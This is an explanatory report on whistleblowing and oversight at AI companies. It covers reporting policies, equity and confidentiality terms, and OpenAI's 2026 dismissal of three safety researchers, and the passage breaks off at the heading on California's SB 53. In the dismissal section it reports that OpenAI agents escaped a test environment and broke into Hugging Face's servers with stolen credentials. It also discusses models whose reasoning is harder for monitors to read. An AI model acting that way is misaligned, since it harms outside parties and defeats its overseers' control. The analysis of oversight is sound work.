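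The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch noted that OpenAI had tested on a different selection of problems and might have used more computing power or a better set-up. OpenAI had also changed the model before releasing it.

Besiroglu promised that contributors to future projects would be told at the start who was paying, who could see their work and what it was for. When Epoch added a harder tier of problems in 2025, again with OpenAI funding, it disclosed this and said which problems it was holding back. The mathematicians who wrote problems for the tier could consider this before agreeing to contribute.

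### Who was kept from knowing

The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements bound individuals, who knew what they had signed but could not warn anyone else. At OpenAI, their silence kept later recruits from learning that the "general release" in their joining papers would become a lifelong ban on criticism. It also misled anyone who assumed that silent former staff were content. Epoch's contract bound an organisation, whose staff then had to keep the secret from the mathematicians whose work they were buying. The mathematicians had not promised to protect OpenAI's identity, and could have discussed it freely if anyone had told them.

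OpenAI's contract barred people from saying they were bound by it, which ruled out the remedy proposed in the discussion of Leverage. People who are free to speak can instead announce that they are under no such obligation, as Cullen O'Keefe did after leaving OpenAI's policy staff in 2024. This works badly when almost everyone has signed, as seems to have been the case at OpenAI, because too few people can make the announcement.

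The secrecy ended differently in each case. At OpenAI, Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth, and journalists then obtained the documents. At Anthropic, Habryka published what he had learned in private, and the company confirmed much of it within weeks, while OpenAI's embarrassment was still recent. At Epoch, the contract allowed disclosure once o3 was public, but Epoch did little more than add an acknowledgement to a paper until a reader drew attention to that acknowledgement. Under the contract, Epoch could have written to its contributors on 20 December, a month before the LessWrong post.

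### Equity and confidentiality in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved away from buying silence about safety, but people who leave still have financial reasons to be careful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. He had been there for four months and Anthropic's stock starts to vest after six, so he left with none of it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that competition would push it to.

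Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, when he warned about the whole industry. Under the exit papers OpenAI used until 2024, the warning could have put that equity at risk. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI had since ended a vesting restriction for new hires. Employees whose equity vests sooner can afford to leave sooner, provided they can sell it.

Fortune's *'I'm just stuck'* (2026) profiled a former OpenAI researcher with about $700,000 of equity that he thought was overvalued but could not sell. Someone in this position loses money if the company's reputation suffers, whether or not they have promised to protect it. Readers can allow for this if former employees say how much equity they hold when they praise or criticise the company.

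Confidentiality duties also remain, and employers still enforce them. In October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that OpenAI accused the researchers of violating its rules for handling sensitive information. An employee may now be free to call a company reckless but could still lose their job for sharing a document that shows it.

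## How OpenAI, Anthropic and small nonprofits say they handle reports

An employee who cannot safely show a document to outsiders can still report its contents to the employer. OpenAI, Anthropic and two much smaller organisations, AI Safety South Africa and PauseAI, have published rules for handling such reports. Anyone deciding whether to use these channels needs to know who will read the report, whether that person works for the accused, and what to do if nobody answers.

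People who report misconduct usually go to their employer first. Three-quarters of those who won rewards from the US securities regulator for reporting misconduct had done so, according to a 2021 official report cited in *AI Companies*, a campaign page from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

### OpenAI's rules in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI (2026) says it launched its Integrity Line, a 24-hour service that accepts anonymous reports, in April 2024, the month before Vox revealed the company's exit contracts. That October, the company issued its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2024), which let officers, employees and contract workers report to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The policy also forbade them to try to identify anyone who had used the line anonymously.

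That policy set no deadlines. OpenAI might tell people the result of their report, but only if they gave their names, and it asked them not to investigate themselves. Reports of some kinds of misconduct went to the board's audit committee. Complaints about a business decision, such as a product launch, went to the team responsible for that subject, so a researcher who thought a launch was reckless might have been complaining to the people who planned it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed to another conflict of interest, because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

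The policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January 2026 gives the main role in handling reports to a compliance team, which manages the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. It may also contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases, including those about harassment, to ask about retaliation. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had no specific timelines, according to the institute's survey of AI companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

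OpenAI now handles AI safety concerns separately from misconduct. Its examples of safety concerns include gaps in testing and failures to follow its Preparedness Framework, its published rules on dangerous capabilities. The compliance team discusses the concern with subject experts and may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI describes this as a check that the right people are deciding with enough information, not a formal investigation. A researcher who reports that managers launched a model too early may learn only that the proper managers made the decision. The deadlines apply only to misconduct, and for safety concerns OpenAI promises to say when the review is over but not how long it will take.

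The same event can be either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists failing to follow its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but treats an intentional violation of an AI safety policy as misconduct. Someone who reports that a team skipped a promised test probably doesn't know whether the team did so intentionally, and so can't tell whether anyone will investigate.

Under the newer policy, OpenAI says that it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and that it can exchange messages with them through the reporting line. This improves anonymity, but the main text no longer forbids staff to try to find out who made a report. If only three people saw an incident, a manager who recognises it in a report can narrow down who made the report without any metadata. The old rule at least prohibited the manager from asking which of them had reported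 it.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle treatment, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Employers need an exception like this, because otherwise staff could escape a deserved bad review by filing a report. But a manager who was retaliating would also describe the treatment as feedback or performance management.

OpenAI's policy allows staff to go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. On paper, this settles an allegation in the 2024 complaint to the securities regulator that employees needed the company's consent to do so. However, OpenAI does not list external evaluators among these outside authorities, and the same policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) recounts how this distinction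 became important to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, who deny the accusation against them.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the old policy and judged that the new one at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI said it had started the revision before receiving them. AIWI found no appeal route and no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders, and could not tell how independent the compliance team was. It also warned that employees usually cannot enforce a company's own policy in court.

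### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, includes commitments to report on the risks of the company's models and to get outside reviews of those reports. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate policy on reporting breaches of the RSP. A researcher can use that policy if she thinks Anthropic left required material out of a risk report, but to report harassment by her manager she has to use other policies, which Anthropic has not made public.

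AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic's reporting channel, which is open to employees, board members and, apparently, research partners and evaluation organisations. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Those about the officer go to Anthropic's president instead.

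The president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee who believed that the chief executive had pressed the officer to overlook a breach would therefore have to tell either the officer or the chief executive's sister. Either might handle the report fairly, but the employee would have good reason to hesitate.

What an employee can report also depends on the commitments in the RSP at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised version 3.0 for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. If Anthropic no longer promises to pause in some situation, continuing development is not a breach, and an employee who thinks it reckless has nothing to report under this policy. The RSP reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

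The institute graded a version of the reporting policy dated 24 March 2026. It gave Anthropic full marks for protecting people who report that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, and gave OpenAI two out of ten for the same protection. But Anthropic scored zero for deadlines and appeals.

### Two small organisations

AI Safety South Africa runs events and a community for people interested in AI safety, and PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Their policies mainly cover how people treat one another, and would be little use to someone reporting a skipped safety test.

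AI Safety South Africa's *Code of Conduct*, last updated in March 2026, offers four ways to report: a form, a staff member, an outside contact and the executive director. People can fill in the form anonymously, but then nobody can reply to them. The organisation recommends the outside contact for complaints about its core team. That person uses a personal email address, so a complaint need not pass through the organisation's accounts. The organisation also asks members to avoid "activities that could compromise AISSA's reputation or effectiveness". The clause also mentions conflicts of interest and may be aimed at them, but a member could read it as a warning against public criticism.

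PauseAI has a more detailed procedure, though only for sexual harassment. A designated safeguarding contact acknowledges a complaint within three working days, interviews both sides and any witnesses, and gives the accused a summary of the allegations and a chance to reply before any formal action. PauseAI also warns that it can keep a complaint confidential but may not be able to keep the complainant anonymous, because at a small event the details may reveal who complained.

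PauseAI wrote in its policy that an independent route "must always be available" for complaints about the safeguarding contact or senior leaders. In June 2026 the policy still listed the outside adviser or board contact for this route as "to be confirmed". People unhappy with the outcome of a complaint are supposed to appeal to the same unnamed contact.

The table compares the four policies. The entries for Anthropic follow AIWI's description and the institute's grades.

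| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AI Safety South Africa | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors | Employees, board members, apparently research partners | Community members and event participants | Anyone who experiences or witnesses harassment |
| What counts | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the RSP | Breaches of the code | Sexual harassment |
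| Who receives it | Manager, HR, legal, security or compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff contact, outside contact or executive director | Safeguarding contact or deputy |
| Anonymity | Yes, with replies | Yes, with replies | Yes, without replies | No guarantee |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes | None stated | Yes |
| Deadlines | Two business days to acknowledge misconduct, 30 days for an update | None credited | None stated | Three working days to acknowledge |
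| Appeal for the complainant | None stated | None credited | None stated | To a contact not yet named |
| When a leader is accused | May notify the audit committee | President hears complaints about the officer | Outside contact | Contact not yet named |

AI Safety South Africa lets people it has punished appeal to the executive director. If he imposed the punishment, he would be reviewing his own decision.

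### A complaint about the person in charge

Suppose a researcher hears the head of her organisation threaten to fire a colleague who has asked again why a promised safety test was never run. Two other employees are in the room.

At a large company with OpenAI's rules, she can send an anonymous report through the Integrity Line and should get an acknowledgement within two business days. The threat is probably misconduct, but the missing test may count only as a safety concern, so different people could handle each part of her report. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator. In the institute's 2025 survey, it said its staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval.

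Even so, every investigator the company employs ultimately works for the chief executive, who is the accused. The investigator is supposed to take the findings to "the appropriate manager", but a chief executive has no manager except the board. OpenAI says it may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations, but does not say it must. The company's size does little to hide the researcher's identity, because the chief executive knows that only four employees heard the threat.

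If she works at a ten-person nonprofit with rules like AI Safety South Africa's, she can call the outside contact, whose job doesn't depend on the director. The contact can listen, give advice and agree the next steps with her. But the code doesn't give the contact power to overrule the director, and it doesn't mention a board. With rules like PauseAI's, the route designed for her complaint gives her nobody to report to. She could go to the safeguarding contact, but in an organisation this small, that person may well report to the director.

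The nonprofit could fix most of this with a few sentences that name a board member who is not a friend of the director, name an outsider as a second contact, promise a reply within a week, and state that the board will decide any complaint about the director. It would also help to say what happens if that board member does not reply. PauseAI already has a rule for an independent contact and only needs to add the name.

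### The campaign for published policies

In July 2025 AIWI began asking AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. More than 35 people and organisations, including former employees of AI companies, signed the call. AIWI argued that these policies contain no trade secrets, and that people choosing between employers should be able to compare them. The Information reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

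AIWI grades companies only on openness. Level 0 means a company says it has a policy, Level 1 that it has published the policy in enough detail for outsiders to assess it, and Level 2 that it also publishes evidence of how well the system works. This evidence could include the number of reports, complaints of retaliation, and reporters who later left the company. When the campaign began, only OpenAI had reached Level 1. Anthropic published a partial policy in December, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had still not published theirs. No company had reached Level 2, although Anthropic promised to monitor its system and have it reviewed internally and externally.

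Employees would learn much more from Level 2 than from a policy, but the figures can be hard to interpret, since a company with few reports may have few problems or staff who are afraid to report them. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only an association, and well-run companies may simply attract more reports, but it is a good reason not to treat a high count as an embarrassment. AIWI also cites a study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

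In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute scored nine companies on the content of their whistleblowing policies, using 29 criteria drawn from international standards and AI-specific concerns. Anthropic got 5.7 out of ten, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0, while the other four got 0.5 or less. None scored anything for measuring whether its system worked.

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous contact, which OpenAI's 2026 policy does offer, and ten for a separate channel for complaints about executives, which AIWI could not find. Correcting the first score would raise OpenAI's overall score by a quarter of a point, almost level with Anthropic's, and correcting the second would lower it by the same amount.

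Companies' own survey answers also count towards the scores. Google came second without publishing a full policy, largely because of its survey response. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management independently. None of them said its policy promised specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, to people who suffered retaliation. Meta earned its 4.7 for policy quality while, according to the institute, it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a memoir about the company.

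### Whether insiders trust the reporting lines

Little survey evidence exists on how employees of frontier developers see these channels. AIWI has published remarks from an anonymous survey of insiders without saying how many people took part. One respondent did not know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI also heard from a former insider that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage anyone who wanted to learn the rules before reporting a manager. These remarks do not show how common such fears are.

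A survey by Movchan Agency produced a much more dramatic figure. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who kept quiet about a colleague's inflated accuracy figure would count. It also covered only meetings, and people who stay silent there might still use an anonymous line. The 82% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic who distrust the official channels.

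Insiders have some reason for caution about reporting internally. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US securities regulator involved people who had first reported internally. A large share is expected, because most people report internally first. But if three-quarters of all reporters do so, they would still be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the rest. The real ratio could be quite different, because the three-quarters figure covers only people who won rewards. Part of the gap may also arise because employers may never learn of confidential reports to a regulator, and so can't punish the people who made them.

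In June 2026 AIWI was running what may be a better survey, collecting anonymous answers from staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with approval from Coventry University's ethics board. The survey asks what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. It also includes small questions that only someone working inside these companies could answer, to screen out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report. It has to win the trust of the same nervous employees, but it tells them that it collects no metadata and then, further down the same page, that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

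## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Some safety staff at OpenAI talk to nonprofit researchers and external evaluators as part of their work, but the company's reporting policy does not list them among the outside authorities employees may go to. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The three deny this and say their contacts with outsiders stayed within the limits of their jobs.

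### The Hugging Face hack and the article about Astra

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an external evaluator, to audit the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

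The other background issue was whether people can still follow a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and a person or a second program can read it and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. A design that moves the reasoning out of readable text may work better, but it weakens this check. Balesni says he worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible.

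On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. The technique improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to humans, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI treated the article in The Information as a possible leak and tried to trace its source. Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny being the source.

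The worry about Astra had some basis, regardless of who passed it on. Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, note that OpenAI acknowledged in its white paper that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. Two days before the release, OpenAI's chief scientist had said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability".

According to the Journal's longer story, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), the three had fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. Their campaign gave OpenAI a reason to suspect them when a critical article appeared, but it would also have given any manager who resented it a reason to want them dismissed.

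### The phone checks and the dismissals

In September OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, in which messages were set to delete themselves after a chosen time. OpenAI suspected the three of passing him details of its internal model designs.

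Reports differ on how many of the three researchers had been writing to Greenblatt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, refers to the chats as belonging to all three, while Free Press Journal attributes the chats to "some of them".

The date of the dismissals is also unsettled. Free Press Journal gives 1 October, and Koch and his co-authors put them two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord on 29 September. But CBS News had OpenAI's statement by 11:04 a.m. San Francisco time on 1 October, so the company had dismissed the three early that morning or before then. Korbak on 8 October and OpenAI on 9 October both wrote that it had happened "last week". These accounts place the dismissals between Monday 28 September and the morning of Thursday 1 October. Some outlets may have mistaken the day the news broke for the day of the dismissals.

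The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, without naming anyone. It reported that three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and it later named them, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and it also told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

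According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the company's Mission Advisory Council, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals and the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its advanced models open to monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators less access.

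OpenAI replied on X the next morning. As quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman with 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

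The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to maintain its pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

They had a particular reason to doubt that OpenAI would tell them about internal warnings, because its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the warnings reported by The New York Times. Citing the newspaper, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of it, which suggests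 that better monitoring could have given the company time to act.

The lawmakers called Korbak, Balesni and Wang "apparent whistleblowers", but the three say that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they describe their outside contacts as ordinary work. They may still have suffered retaliation, because people can also lose their jobs for arguing with their managers.

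### What each of them was told

OpenAI has given the public one explanation for all three dismissals, while the three describe three different ones.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but never in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Forlini that all three had committed a number of violations, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. If Korbak was METR's contact, OpenAI must have expected him to discuss some things with METR that other employees could not. The disagreement would then be about whether he shared more than the company had agreed to share, or used a channel it had not approved.

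Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not finished doing so. Koch and his co-authors add that, by her account, she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes. A company could reasonably dismiss someone for deliberately looking through an executive's messages, but if Wang's account is complete, dismissal was a very harsh response to a mistake that IT had made possible.

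Her case also fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI dismissed all three for talking to outsiders, since an executive's inbox is unrelated to METR or Greenblatt. Wang nevertheless drew a wider warning from it, writing that anyone at OpenAI who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the joint letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. That leaves open whether what remained was still confidential. A researcher may think a document is harmless once names and numbers are removed, while a security officer may think the topic alone reveals a design. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

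### What could tell a breach from retaliation

The public evidence consists of statements by both sides and press reports that rely partly on anonymous sources. OpenAI may have good reasons for publishing no more, since a detailed account could reveal the information it wants to protect, expose private messages or affect a lawsuit. But a company with a weak case would also have reason to withhold details.

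Most of the disputed facts can be checked against records. Wang's request to the IT department, her opening of the email and her report of it should each be timestamped. METR should still have at least some of what Korbak sent, and whoever negotiated its access should know what he was allowed to send. Balesni's materials could be compared with the originals to see what he removed. An independent reviewer could examine all this without publishing any technical details. The board's Safety and Security Committee, to which the three wrote, could hire an outside law firm and publish the firm's conclusions, as Effective Ventures did with its review of Owen Cotton-Barratt.

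OpenAI could have retaliated even if all three broke a rule, because a company can use a real breach as an excuse. An investigator would also need to know how OpenAI treats people who do the same things but have not criticised it. If a sales manager opened the wrong inbox, reported it at once and only got a reminder about passwords, Wang's dismissal would look suspicious. If OpenAI had dismissed several engineers that year for discussing unreleased models with friends at other companies, Balesni's dismissal would look more like routine enforcement.

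The timing helps OpenAI's case a little, because the investigation reportedly started in response to a newspaper article and not a complaint by any of the three. However, OpenAI has not publicly said that it found the article's source. The investigation began with a leak and ended with a mistakenly opened email, so it had moved some way from its purpose. Security staff will probably find some broken rule if they search anyone's phone and accounts for long enough.

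The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of leaking than they may seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 researchers have leaked a design, and that 9 of those 10 used disappearing messages, as did 45 of the 90 innocent researchers, for ordinary privacy. Finding the setting on a researcher's phone then raises the chance that they leaked from 10% to about 17% (9 out of 54). If only 5% of the innocent researchers used it, the chance would rise to about 67%. OpenAI would therefore need to know how common the setting is among its staff. If the company had a clear rule against using such messages for work, turning them on would itself be a breach. Deleted messages also leave an innocent researcher unable to show what they wrote.

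The phone checks may do more to silence staff than the dismissals. A personal phone can contain messages to a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator, as well as complaints from colleagues who asked for confidentiality. Employees have the right to contact a regulator without telling OpenAI, but unlocking a phone for the security team may reveal that they did. Employees who refuse could look guilty. A company that needs to inspect phones could ask an outside lawyer to search them and hand over only the messages that concern the suspected leak.

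### Why safety researchers talk to people outside

Much of the contact between company safety staff and outside researchers is informal. Over lunch or in a group chat, someone at a company may describe a problem with a monitoring method in general terms and ask a friend at a nonprofit whether the reasoning is sound. Nobody signs an agreement for each conversation. The company researcher is expected to know what is secret and leave it out.

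Such talk is useful in a small field. The best critic of a safety test may work at another organisation, and a friend there can point out a flaw in ten minutes, when a formal agreement might take a month. Some safety work also requires companies to cooperate. If keeping a model's reasoning readable makes it slower or less capable, a company that does so could fall behind one that doesn't, so companies have to agree to do it. Balesni's job was to arrange such a commitment, which must have required him to talk to people outside OpenAI.

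Outsiders also learn from these conversations which questions to ask, because an external evaluator can request a document only if it knows or guesses that the document exists. Koch and his co-authors point out that Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI did, and that OpenAI kept quiet about at least one other incident involving its agents for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman acknowledged that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. A researcher who saw this could well conclude that official disclosures were not enough.

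### The case for approved channels only

A company that allows only approved channels can reply that it did not choose these friends to receive its secrets. An outside researcher has usually signed no confidentiality agreement, may talk to staff at several competing companies, and may store messages on a phone that is easy to hack. An honest employee can also reveal more than they intend. For example, they might mention that a monitoring tool no longer works on the next model, without describing the model's design. A listener who has heard elsewhere that the model is unusually cheap to run might then guess that it no longer reasons in words.

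Companies also have to guard against spies. A few weeks before the dismissals, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. Nobody has suggested that the three researchers were involved. Still, a security team in that position will want rules that don't depend on judging employees' motives, since a spy could also claim to be discussing safety with a friend. OpenAI wrote on 9 October that it "cannot do the work in front of us without a high degree of trust".

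These are good reasons to control technical details, but weaker reasons to control whom employees talk to. An absolute rule would mostly bind conscientious people, who would stop asking outsiders for help, while anyone determined to leak could evade it by buying a second phone. It would also give managers a way to get rid of critics if most safety staff broke the rule every week and the company enforced it only occasionally.

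Clearer rules on sharing information would help both researchers and OpenAI. The company could list topics that staff may always discuss, such as published work and general safety methods, and topics that always need approval, such as unreleased designs. It could name someone to answer questions about unclear cases within a day, and ask staff to keep work-related messages for a fixed period. Researchers could then show that they had followed the rules, and the company could show that someone it dismissed had broken them.

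### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than today's. Izmailov had worked on reasoning and, for a time, on safety.

Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi presented the details of the firing as true "at least according to Leopold". Like Balesni, Aschenbrenner described his actions as ordinary consultation, while the company regarded them as a breach.

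When a company dismisses people for leaking without saying what they leaked, others speculate. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* acknowledged that nobody outside the company knew what information was involved, then suggested that it might be about Q*, an OpenAI project that had become public some months earlier, because the two men's work fitted. Aschenbrenner's brainstorming document sounds nothing like a leak about Q*. In 2026 Korbak, Balesni and Wang similarly had to deny that they were behind the article on Astra.

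In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive for a reason unrelated to confidential information. In the preceding weeks she had objected to a product launch she considered risky and raised concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies the discrimination.

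Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that this discourages everyone still at the company. An employer also has difficulty clearing itself in public, because evidence about how she treated a colleague would expose that colleague too.

These cases look worse together than they do separately, but part of the pattern would exist even at a fair employer. Safety staff are employed to object to risky launches, so a dismissal for any reason will often come soon after an objection. Better evidence would come from comparing how often OpenAI dismisses safety staff who have recently objected to something with how often it dismisses those with similar jobs and records who haven't. OpenAI has the data to make that comparison, and an outside reviewer could publish the two rates without naming anyone.

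### Two people who resigned

Jacob Coxon and David Robinson both left their companies by choice. Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with his warning about extinction. Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

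Coxon and Robinson could choose when to speak, and neither had to begin by denying misconduct. People could argue about whether Coxon was right about extinction or whether Robinson was right about OpenAI's culture. After the October dismissals, much of the discussion was about Signal settings and an executive's inbox, although the three researchers had written at length about monitoring and outside evaluators.

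Resigning has its own drawbacks. Coxon forfeited his Anthropic stock, and anyone who leaves can no longer see what happens next or argue against it in a meeting. A company can also disagree with a general warning without releasing any documents. Robinson spoke as a critic who had seen how OpenAI assembled its safety reports, but a former employee still bound by confidentiality may be unable to give the examples that would persuade a sceptic.

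### What outside evaluators may publish

Formal access could replace some of the informal contact. On 12 September Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. In the White House accord that OpenAI's president signed on 29 September, companies promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors objected that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI could answer that it had promised access on terms it would negotiate, and had not authorised employees to set their own. But on those terms an evaluator may see only what the company has agreed to show.

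Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees, and it compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The comparison with banks overlooks that a bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank cannot send the examiner away after a bad report. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them there. The ban on vetoes protects a finished report, but an evaluator that hopes to stay may still hesitate over the wording while writing it.

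In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and may ask for a delay before publication. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had feared that the dismissals would end OpenAI's work with METR. That work has continued, though possibly on narrower terms.

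OpenAI's right to redact seems broader than Anthropic's, because a company can regard nearly everything about an unreleased model as confidential. If a company requests a delay, the assessor still makes the final decision, but even a voluntary delay matters if the model goes on sale in the meantime. Assessors could limit both problems by marking every redaction, stating whether the missing text affects their conclusions, and recording how long the company asked them to wait.

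Neither right makes much difference if employees are afraid to talk to the assessors. After what Korbak says happened to him, a cautious employee might answer only the question an assessor asks, or send the assessor to a manager. OpenAI could reassure employees by stating in writing that any of them may approach an embedded assessor without permission, and by telling them which subjects, if any, they must not discuss.

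## What the law protects, and what it leaves out

Employees can seldom enforce a company's promises in court, so they also need a statute to protect them. California passed one that applies to AI developers in 2025, and Congress has been considering a broader one. Neither offers much protection to people at small nonprofits, who depend on ordinary employment and defamation law.

### California's SB 53

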